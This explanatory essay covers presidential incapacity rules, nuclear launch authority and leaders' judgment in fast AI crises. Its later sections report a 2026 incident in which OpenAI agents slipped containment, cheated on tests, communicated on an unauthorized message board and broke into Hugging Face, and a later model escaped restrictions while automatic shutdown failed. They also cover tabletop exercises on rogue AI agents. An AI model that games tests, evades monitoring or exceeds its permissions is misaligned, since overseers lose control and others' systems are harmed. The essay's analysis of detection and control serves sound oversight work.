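Under Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the president sends a written declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore, a senior senator. The vice president then becomes acting president, without a vote, until the president sends a second letter. George W. Bush did this in 2002 and 2007 and Joe Biden in 2021, each time for a routine procedure under anesthesia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024). Reagan used it informally for cancer surgery in 1985, writing that he doubted the drafters had such short periods in mind. Reagan's transfer lasted about eight hours and Biden's lasted 85 minutes.

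Planned anesthesia is an easy case, because the president knows when he will be unconscious and decides when to take his powers back. The briefing suggests that Section 3 might also cover a period of intense grief. It could plausibly cover a high fever or a course of strong drugs, but presidents have not used it that way. Donald Trump kept his powers in October 2020 while he was in hospital with Covid-19, where his doctors gave him dexamethasone, a powerful corticosteroid. A temporary transfer would have been a reasonable precaution, whether or not the drug affected him.

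Section 4 is for a president who cannot or will not step aside.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the president unable to serve | The vice president and a majority of the cabinet (8 of 15 department heads), or of another body that Congress creates by law | None; the vice president takes over at once |
| Declare that the inability is over | The president | At any time, and as often as he likes |
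| Contest the president's declaration | The vice president and a majority of the cabinet or the other body | Four days, or the president resumes his powers |
| Decide the dispute | Congress, by two-thirds of those voting in each house | 48 hours to assemble if it is not in session, then 21 days |

A dispute could therefore last 4 + 2 + 21 = 27 days. On the usual reading of the text, the vice president stays in charge throughout. If either house falls short of two-thirds, or Congress does not vote in time, the president gets his powers back. He remains president either way, because Section 4 takes away only his powers.

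If every member votes, a two-thirds majority is 290 representatives and 67 senators. Removing a president permanently through impeachment takes the same 67 senators but only a simple majority of the House. The amendment's sponsors wanted the threshold to be this high. They insisted that Section 4 was not a way to get rid of an unpopular or failed president.

### Why nobody has used Section 4

Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the cabinet cannot declare a president unable to serve unless the vice president agrees, and a vice president who starts the process will look like a usurper. The president chose the cabinet members and can dismiss them, possibly before they vote. A House committee said in 1965 that acting department heads could take part, but some senators questioned this, so a president who fired half the cabinet might also create a legal dispute over whether the acting replacements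 could vote. The amendment does not define "unable", and the Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*.

On March 30, 1981, a gunman shot Reagan, and surgeons operated on him under general anesthesia. He was clearly unable to serve, so the difficulties described above do not explain why power was not transferred. Vice President George Bush was flying back from Texas. White House lawyers had drafted the transfer papers, but an aide, Richard Darman, locked them in his safe because he thought that discussing them would cause alarm. Meanwhile, hospital staff had cut off Reagan's clothes and thrown them away, along with the card that carried his nuclear codes. Knight-Boyle reports that the FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can. Reagan's aides did not pursue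 a transfer, even in so clear a case, because they were afraid of looking as though they had lost control.

In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the House voted 223 to 205 to ask Vice President Mike Pence to invoke Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Pence had already refused, saying the amendment dealt with incapacity and was not a means of punishment. The House was objecting to Trump's conduct rather than a medical condition, so Pence's reading was close to that of the amendment's sponsors. The House impeached Trump the next day.

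Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment is better suited to a president in a coma than to one who is sometimes confused but can still go on television and say he feels fine. Most conditions that could distort a crisis decision resemble the second case.

### Britain and North Korea

Britain has no equivalent of Section 4 of the US Twenty-fifth Amendment and mostly manages without one. A prime minister needs the support of the House of Commons, so ministers and the governing party can force one out without proving illness. Ministers can also cover for a short absence. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him and the cabinet kept governing.

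Colleagues can replace a British prime minister more quickly than the American procedure can remove a president, but only if they want to act. Winston Churchill had a stroke in June 1953, while Anthony Eden, his expected successor, was recovering from bile duct surgery in Boston. Churchill's ministers could have replaced him but chose to wait, partly to give Eden time to recover. His doctors drafted a statement that mentioned a disturbance of the circulation in his brain, but senior ministers removed the phrase, and the public heard only that he needed rest. Newspaper owners who knew the truth kept quiet. R. A. Butler chaired the cabinet, while Churchill's private secretary and his son-in-law dealt with many of his papers. Churchill recovered well enough to address his party in October and stayed in office until April 1955.

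Kim Jong Il, who inherited power in North Korea from his father in 1994, had a stroke in August 2008. When he missed a parade for the state's sixtieth anniversary that September, officials denied that anything was wrong. Kim died in December 2011, and state media took two days to announce it. François-Xavier Roux, a French neurosurgeon who had treated him in Pyongyang, publicly confirmed the stroke only after his death.

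A ruler like Kim Jong Il has good reason to hide an illness, because supporters who expect him to die soon have less reason to stay loyal, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue. The one visible effect of Kim's illness was that he began promoting his youngest son as his successor. No institution could ask whether his judgment had suffered, and foreign governments facing a new nuclear power had to guess who was making its decisions.

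### Ten minutes to decide

Sole launch authority is the US president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. It rests on the president's role as commander in chief and on a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. Harry Truman wanted civilians, not generals, to control the bomb. According to Knight-Boyle, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make this decision, and that "history had given him this power".

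According to the Congressional Research Service, a president warned of a missile attack would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who would describe the attack and the options. The president would pick a prepared plan from a briefcase that a military aide carries, prove his identity with the codes on his card and give the order. His advisers could object but not overrule him. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has written that officers must follow legal orders from a proper authority. Doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

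Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from a submarine near the coast might take half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond, because the military needs the rest of the time to detect and assess the attack and to carry out a launch. If the warning came at 3 a.m., he might be groggy for some of those minutes.

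Any transfer of power under Section 4 would have to happen before the warning came. Section 4 has no minimum waiting period, but the vice president and eight cabinet members would have to find one another, agree that the president was unable to serve and send a written declaration to two congressional leaders, all while he was on the line with his commanders. They would also need to know that he was impaired, and most of them would not be on the call.

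The president does not have to launch in those minutes. American submarines would survive a first attack, and Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy allows a president to "ride out" a strike and answer later. Waiting would also protect against false alarms, which the United States had several times during the Cold War. But an exhausted or panicking president may be the least likely to see this option, since stress encourages people to decide before they have considered all the alternatives.

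Other nuclear decisions are slower. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president considering a first strike might have days or weeks to think (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott worried about such a decision (2026, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*). Officials would have time to use Section 4 in that case if the vice president was willing.

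### The dispute over Biden

In February 2024 Robert Hur, a special counsel who had investigated Joe Biden's handling of classified documents, wrote that a jury would probably see the president as a well-meaning elderly man with a poor memory. The White House called the remark gratuitous. Later that month Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty after an examination that included neurological checks but no cognitive test. On June 27 Biden lost his train of thought several times in a televised debate with Trump. Biden withdrew from the race 24 days later and remained president until January 2025, when he was 82.

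After the June 2024 debate, some Republicans called for invoking Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. Most of the Democrats who wanted Biden to withdraw argued that he would lose the election, and few suggested that he should leave office immediately. Pressure from his party ended his candidacy, roughly as a British party can remove a prime minister, but he kept his powers as president.

In 2025 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee investigated whether aides had hidden a decline in Biden's condition. O'Connor refused to answer its questions, citing medical confidentiality and his right not to incriminate himself. In October the majority reported that aides had hidden Biden's decline, and it disputed the validity of actions that staff had signed for him with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. Democrats on the committee replied that witnesses had described Biden making his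 own decisions, and he insisted that he had. The majority collected accounts of a tired and forgetful man, but it did not show that aides had taken any particular decision without his knowledge. The accounts are relevant to whether he had changed, but they do not establish whether he would have decided anything differently in better health.

### The dispute over Trump

On April 30, 2026, a group of 36 physicians and other mental health professionals called for Trump's lawful removal from office. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, reproduces the full statement in *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026). The signers cited behavior including rambling speech, apparent sleepiness at public events, grandiose claims, reckless threats and as many as 150 social media posts in one night. They concluded that he lacked the capacity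 to do his job and stressed his sole authority over nuclear weapons. Two Democratic senators' offices had the statement entered in the Congressional Record.

The White House gave a very different account a month later. Trump's physician, Sean Barbabella, reported on May 29 that the president was in "excellent health" and "fully fit" to serve, after an examination involving 22 specialists. Trump scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test for dementia and milder impairment, the same score his doctors reported in 2018 and 2025. ABC News notes that critics have faulted earlier reports on Trump's health for lacking detail. In October, EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Trump's Physician Must Stay Within Three Minutes of Him* (2026) described a reported rule that would help in a medical emergency but has no bearing on the argument about his judgment.

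Neither document settles that argument. The signers relied only on public behavior, and some of what they listed, such as threats against political opponents, is also the subject of ordinary political dispute. They wrote of a marked deterioration but published no systematic comparison with Trump's earlier speech or conduct. Barbabella examined the president but also works for him, and the screening test he reported measures memory, attention and language better than restraint.

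The dispute continued in late 2026. Ornedo (2026), in *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment After Morning Meltdown*, reported new demands to use the amendment on November 12, after a series of social media posts. By the end of the month, Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, was asking for more openness about the president's health, according to Jihen (2026), in *Santé mentale de Donald Trump*. In 2024 and again in 2026, most of the politicians who wanted to use Section 4 belonged to the party that did not hold the White House. Under Section 4, only the president's own vice president and cabinet can start the process, unless Congress creates another body.

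### Opinions from a distance

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which bars its members from giving an opinion on someone without examining the person and getting their permission. The rule followed a 1964 magazine survey about Barry Goldwater, who sued the publisher for libel and won. It does not cover neurologists or psychologists who do not belong to the association. In 2017 the association's ethics committee made clear that the rule applies to any opinion that draws on psychiatric training, even one that names no disorder.

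The 36 signers acknowledged that they had not examined Trump and that he was not their patient. They said that a formal diagnosis was not their role, that they were describing behavior anyone could observe, and that medical ethics obliged them to warn of a danger to the public.

This is a better defense against the charge of diagnosing from afar than against the charge of breaking the rule. A statement that someone has delusional beliefs and lacks the capacity for office is a professional opinion, and the signers called it one. Supporters of an exception for dangerous leaders often cite court rulings that require therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but those rulings concern patients the therapist has treated. The signers also presented Schlesinger's 1974 instruction to the military as established fact, although the story rests on recollections.

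A better argument against the rule is that if only doctors who have examined a president may speak, and the president chooses those doctors and decides what they release, the public will hear from a psychiatrist only when the news is good. The rule protects people from careless diagnosis, and past careless diagnoses give it a strong justification, but it was never designed to find out whether a president is well.

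### Raskin's commission

Congress has never created the alternative body that Section 4 allows. Two bills in 2017 proposed one, and Raskin introduced another on April 14, 2026. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8275* (2026), would set up a commission of 17 members. The leaders of both parties in each house would appoint a total of eight doctors, half of them psychiatrists. Each party's leaders would choose four former senior officials, such as past vice presidents or defense secretaries. These 16 members would then elect the 17th, who would serve as chair.

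The commission could examine the president only if both houses of Congress passed a resolution requiring it. It would then have 72 hours to do so and another 72 to report. If the president refused to be examined, the commission could take that into account. Congressional committees could hold the resolution for 48 hours, so the process could take eight days, not counting debate, which is fast for Congress but far too slow for a missile warning.

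The bill has two weaknesses. First, the commission consists of whoever is appointed, so if one party's leaders refused to name their members, the other party would choose the whole panel. Second, the bill lets the vice president record a disagreement with the commission's findings, but under the Constitution power transfers only if the vice president agrees. *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from Rep. Jamie Raskin's office, acknowledges this requirement. The commission would let a willing vice president act without winning over the cabinet, but it could not transfer power if the vice president refused.

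Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026) pointed out that Republicans controlled Congress and that Trump could veto the bill. By May 6 it had 84 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8275*. It went to the Judiciary and Rules committees, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 8275 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it in committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then take control of the House, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026), so Raskin could reintroduce it with a better chance of a vote. To become law, it would still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

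### What other remedies would catch

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular examinations by an independent medical panel | Serious disease and risky prescriptions that a personal doctor keeps quiet about | Anything that starts between examinations | Loss of privacy, leaks, and fights over who appoints the doctors |
| Routine cognitive tests | Clear problems with memory, attention or language | Recklessness, drunkenness, exhaustion and most drug effects | False alarms, and false reassurance |
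| A second official who must consent to a nuclear first strike | A confused or reckless order, whatever the cause | An order that both people wrongly support | Delay, and possibly a less convincing threat |

An independent panel would have been most useful in 1944, when Frank Lahey's warning about Roosevelt's health stayed private. A panel with a duty to inform party leaders could have given the Democrats a reason to choose the vice president more carefully, or to brief him. It would have helped less with Eden, whose fever came and went within weeks. Panels can also be abused. In November 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had seven doctors certify overnight that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, was unfit to govern. Ben Ali took his place and ruled for 23 years.

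Cognitive tests are cheap, but they can flag more healthy leaders than impaired ones. In the 2005 study that introduced it, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment detected 90% of people with mild impairment and wrongly flagged 13% of healthy people. If 10 out of 100 leaders were impaired, the test would flag 9 of them and about 12 of the 90 healthy ones. A fuller examination could identify the healthy leaders, but a leaked score might end a career first. The test also becomes easier with repetition, and it can miss temporary impairment. Nixon could well have passed one on the morning after Kissinger thought he was drunk.

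A second official would not need to diagnose anyone, which is a great advantage. Most proposals cover only first use, since there may be no time to consult before retaliating. The Congressional Research Service lists several such bills, including the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, which would require Congress to have declared war. Dumbacher reports that few members of Congress have signed on to such bills. Allies without nuclear weapons also want the United States to keep its nuclear threat credible, and some lawyers doubt that Congress can limit a commander in chief in this way.

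Dumbacher also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose how to retaliate but order the military to carry it out later. The delay would allow time to discover a false alarm or a confused president, but she thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because it could weaken deterrence.

The choice of the second official matters as much as the rule. A president can replace a defense secretary who refuses, but cannot dismiss the vice president or the Speaker of the House. Either of those two, however, would need to be reachable at all hours and know enough about the crisis to refuse for good reasons.

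## What a fast-moving AI crisis would demand of leaders

An AI crisis is an emergency that AI systems cause or drive, such as a large cyberattack by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) or a system acting outside its operators' control. Before colleagues can replace an impaired leader, they have to notice the problem and agree about it, which is difficult in an ordinary week and would be harder during an attack on power grids and telephone networks.

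McDermott (2026) argues that new weapons, including those that use AI, put the leaders of nuclear-armed states under more time pressure and make misperception and miscalculation more likely. The biases she describes also affect healthy leaders. Nobody has tested an ill, medicated or exhausted leader in an AI crisis, real or simulated, so any claim about how one would cope is inferred from research on other situations.

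### How an AI crisis could worsen an impairment

| Feature of the crisis | Known effect it could aggravate | Leaders who might be most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Stressed people tend to choose before considering every option | Those on stimulants or alcohol, or just woken up |
| Doubt about who is responsible | Tired people tend to keep to a plan after the facts change | Those who have slept badly for several nights |
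| Unfamiliar technical evidence | Stress harms working memory most in demanding tasks | Those whom arterial disease or sedatives have slowed |
| Repeated shocks over several days | Lapses of attention become more frequent, though people often feel they have adapted | Those with little stamina, like Roosevelt in 1944 |

Sleep loss is the most worrying of these, because an AI crisis may require a complete reversal of policy. Suppose a president spends five days preparing to retaliate against China for a cyberattack, then learns on the sixth that no government launched it. The best response might be to ask China for help. A tired president might cling to the earlier plan. If he had already accused China in public, he would also have a political reason to resist the news.

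Leaders would also have to judge technical evidence. Eden and Kennedy had enough experience of generals and ambassadors to question their advice, even if they did not always do so. Few leaders have comparable experience of AI engineers. A leader would have to keep several unfamiliar claims in mind at once and recognize which ones he or she had not understood. Recognizing this could be even harder on a high dose of a drug like hydrocortisone.

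The effect of a short deadline is less certain, since the students in Keinan's study chose too early even without one. But a deadline makes that mistake harder to correct. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had several days to move away from the air strike he first favored.

AI agents do not sleep, so an attack could continue around the clock. If Roosevelt could work only four hours a day, as Ferrell believed, he would have been available for a sixth of such a crisis. In October 1973 Nixon's aides managed a military alert without him and briefed him at 8 a.m. They could do that for one night, but a week of it would have exhausted them too.

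### What players found hard in exercises

RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play officials and talk through decisions in an invented crisis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

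*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, beginning in the spring of 2025, of a scenario about an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. Players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, when they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason.

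Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | What players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
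| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Working with China at once to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

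Even these steps were difficult. In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down the threatened systems on a large scale, and they did not know which were most vulnerable. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that officials would need to organize a response. Ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

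Uncertainty affected players in different ways. In the RAND exercise, players who feared further attacks leaned toward more aggressive action. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes other cyber crisis games in which doubt about whether a government was responsible led to slower, more tentative responses. One player described the dilemma as needing to "hurry up and wait". An overconfident leader on stimulants might be more likely to act on the fear of a second attack, while a depressed one might use the doubt as a reason to delay. These are guesses, but they are specific enough that evidence from a real case could contradict them.

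In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, senior officials playing cabinet members had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis at all (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Each exercise involved 15 to 20 officials. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had government funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards appeared. Its weights, the numbers that make a model work, were public, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by putting pressure on one company.

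Players had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess FlowGPT independently and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Negotiations with other governments were too slow to help. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had reported that AI companies' own safety plans also set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

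A threshold would especially help an impaired leader, because officials would have made part of the judgment in advance, when they were rested and under less pressure.

A leader who wrongly believes that time has run out may cut off debate just as a leader with a real deadline would. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already succeeded. Nobody could tell the players how much time they really had, but those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

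Some military planners expect attacks to come too fast for people to handle each one individually. Breaking Defense reports on a US Army exercise, set in 2027, with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, an enemy's AI attacked repeatedly, adapting to the Army's defenses. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. If so, deciding before an attack how much defensive systems may do without human approval would be one of a leader's most important decisions.

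None of these exercises measured the effects of impairment. The organizers did not recruit sick players or keep anyone awake, and no lives depended on the players' decisions. In the Robot Insurgency runs, the scenario jumped ahead a week halfway through a two-hour meeting. The players' task was to advise a president, so nobody played that role. Researchers took notes on what players said but did not score the quality of their decisions. Real officials would be under far more strain but would have larger staffs and more information, so the exercises could understate or overstate the difficulty.

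### A model of stress and decision time

*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence*, a preprint posted in April 2026, models how errors of judgment could cause deterrence to fail. In the model, stress, bias and sensitivity to losses increase errors of perception and inference, while more time to decide reduces them. Deterrence fails once these errors reach a critical threshold. Modern military systems make this more likely because they leave leaders less time to decide. The model is about nuclear war, but the same reasoning could apply to an AI crisis.

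A simple formula shows how such a model works:

error = stress × bias × loss sensitivity / decision time

Suppose a rested leader scores 2 for stress, 1 for bias and 3 for loss sensitivity, and has three hours to decide. Multiplying the scores and dividing by the hours gives an error of 2 × 1 × 3 / 3 = 2. If exhaustion raises the stress score to 3, the error rises to 3. With only one hour, the rested leader's error is 6 and the exhausted leader's is 9. Exhaustion adds one point to the error with three hours to decide, but three points with one hour. If the threshold were 7, only the exhausted leader with one hour would cross it.

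All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on the form of the equation. Another simple formula also makes error rise with stress and fall with time:

error = stress + bias + loss sensitivity − decision time

With the same scores, exhaustion now adds one point whether the leader has three hours or one. The two formulas give different answers to the main question a government would have, which is whether a short deadline makes an impairment more dangerous. Knowing that error rises with stress and falls with time is not enough to answer it.

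Measurements could settle whether the model is right, but nobody has measured a leader's stress, bias or loss sensitivity during a nuclear or AI crisis. Nobody knows where the model's threshold is. If researchers assumed that leaders had crossed it whenever deterrence failed, no event could prove the model wrong.

The assumption that more time reduces errors is also too simple, as Eden's three months at Suez show.

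### How long people took in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and looked for ways to cheat on the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

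| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorized internet access | Work continues |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
| July 5 | Another alert follows after agents overload an internal service | Staff take the service offline and make repairs; tests resume on July 7 |
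| July 8 | Agents regain access to the internet | OpenAI does not detect it |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | An alert reveals unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and investigating |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | It informs Hugging Face and goes public the next day |
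| July 25 | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the renewed internet access, and 22 days passed between the June 27 alert and the alert that led it to stop the tests. The agents worked much faster. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they developed a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13.

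Most of the delay came from failing to recognize the problem. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was important. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, stresses that the team that saw the signs in late May did not stop the work or tell its superiors. Even a healthy chief executive would have had little chance to intervene, because the warning had apparently not reached anyone senior enough to understand it.

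The June 27 decision looks terrible in retrospect partly because of outcome bias. The staff knew they were watching a hacking test, so signs of hacking were not surprising. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

By September, detection was much faster. On September 20, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

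That was slower than OpenAI had planned for the most serious alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, set a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so the whole process should take no more than an hour. On September 20 the machine detected the problem well within the target and a person responded almost immediately, but the run continued for more than twice as long as the rule would have allowed.

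A faster response was possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found on July 28 that an OpenAI model had exceeded the limits of one of its tests. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI took longer to decide on a wider pause than to stop one run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, five days after the incident. "Managing frontier AI risk", which it published in November, gives the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1. These dates do not show exactly when executives made the wider decision.

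The alerts of June 27, July 5, July 19 and September 20 all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. With only four dates, this could easily be a coincidence, but a crisis may still begin when senior people are away and the on-call staff are tired. On June 27, the on-call staff made the most important early decision. In such a crisis, their alertness may matter more than the leader's health, although nothing suggests that the staff who let the test continue were impaired.

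It took much longer to understand what had happened. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, 37 days after linking its agents to the break-in. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated from outside the company. OpenAI originally gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. Readers' comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticize the limits on the groups' work and note that the groups relied heavily on AI models, including one that had played a minor part in the incident, to read the evidence. A president dealing with a larger attack of this kind would probably have to act long before experts could explain it.

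### Who could replace an impaired executive?

OpenAI executives decided when to halt training, when to resume it and when to tell the public. Governments were not always well informed. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, and that the authorities were not notified until September.

The US government did not try to take over the decision. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump had agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. So for now, a company executive's judgment may matter more than a president's in the first hours of an AI crisis.

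An executive can have a stroke, take stimulants or go without sleep just as a president can, but is formally easier to remove. A company's board can usually dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, without a medical examination or proof that he is unable to work. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, for reasons unrelated to his health. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to remove a popular executive because of a suspected illness might face the same revolt, and would also have to decide how much of his medical history to reveal.

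Some founders are even harder to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could soon vote out any directors who dismissed him.

Boards are also poorly placed to notice that a chief executive is impaired. Most directors work part-time and see the executive mainly at meetings, where a sick person can make an effort to seem well. Employees see more but depend on the executive for their jobs, much as White House aides depend on the president.

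Voluntary handovers work better. When Steve Jobs took medical leave from Apple in January 2009, he put Tim Cook in charge of daily operations. The public learned of Jobs's liver transplant only in June, from a newspaper. Apple kept the illness largely private, but someone had clear authority to run the company, which matters more in an emergency than disclosure.

An AI company could do the same for shorter absences by naming a deputy who can order a halt whenever the chief executive is ill, asleep or out of reach. It could also let on-call staff stop a run without asking anyone, as OpenAI's August rule appears to do. Neither arrangement would stop an impaired executive from restarting work too soon, so someone else would need the power to overrule him. OpenAI (2026) says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the July break-in, and a company could require a similar committee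 to approve any restart. The committee would need to judge only whether the reasons for restarting were good enough, not the executive's health.

### Would the crisis really be that fast?

Many AI crises could last for weeks or months. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. In the scenario, the virus caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Once such an outbreak had begun, a leader would have to make some urgent choices but would also have time to sleep, consult experts and change course.

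The Hugging Face incident also unfolded slowly, with almost eight weeks between the first signs in late May and the alert of July 19. A crisis that long gives colleagues time to notice changes in a leader and arrange a transfer of power, but it also allows sleep loss to build up and a recurrent illness like Eden's to return.

Automatic halts can give leaders more time in faster crises. OpenAI reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This would have been very useful on September 20 if it had worked. A person or an automated system must still give the order, and the company can stop only the computers it controls. It could not recall a model that anyone can download, which is why the second half of the European exercises was so difficult.

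Some people doubt that the danger is as great as these exercises imply. According to Condon, Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. The exercises cannot prove him wrong, because their designers chose how fast and how severe the invented crises would be. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasized loss of control over AI, and that it is unclear how such a risk might appear in reality.

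The 2026 incidents are better evidence because nobody scripted them. They show that AI agents can break into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to, and that people may not notice for days. But they caused nothing like the deaths and infrastructure failures in the Robot Insurgency scenario. OpenAI also stopped the tests soon after it recognized the problem, so the incidents are weak evidence that a leader would have only minutes to act.

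A government can decide in advance which steps to take automatically in a crisis, even if it doesn't know how fast the crisis would move. The best candidates are steps it could easily reverse. A company that halts a training run because of a false alarm loses time and money but can start again, whereas a president cannot take back a retaliatory strike on a country that had nothing to do with the original attack. Automatic rules for retaliation would also repeat the main fault of the mobilization plans of 1914, which left leaders no room to stop. An impaired leader would be safer with rules that call for isolating a data center at once but require more evidence before any attack on another country.

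## AI advice to a tired or ill leader

A leader who is short of time or energy may turn to an AI model, which can answer questions at 4 a.m. when human advisers are asleep or cannot agree. Its advice could prevent some of an impaired leader's mistakes and cause others. The result depends a lot on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments show that people sometimes give up a correct judgment because a machine's output contradicts it. But people also reject a lot of good advice, and losing sleep does not always make them more trusting.

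### From question to decision

Suppose the power fails in several American cities, and a president who has been awake for 24 hours asks an AI model how to retaliate against China. The question assumes that China caused the failure and that the United States should retaliate. The model could answer competently without mentioning that criminals or a rogue AI agent might be responsible. A rested president might have asked who did it. Stress encourages premature closure, which means deciding before considering all the options, so a frightened leader may have ruled out most of them before consulting the model.

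The wording of a president's question also affects the AI's answer. A president who asks "Why should we strike tonight?" is requesting reasons to strike, while one who asks "What would make a strike tonight a mistake?" is requesting reasons to wait. Both answers could be accurate and still leave opposite impressions. Stimulants can make weak evidence feel convincing, so a president who has taken them is probably more likely to ask for reasons to strike.

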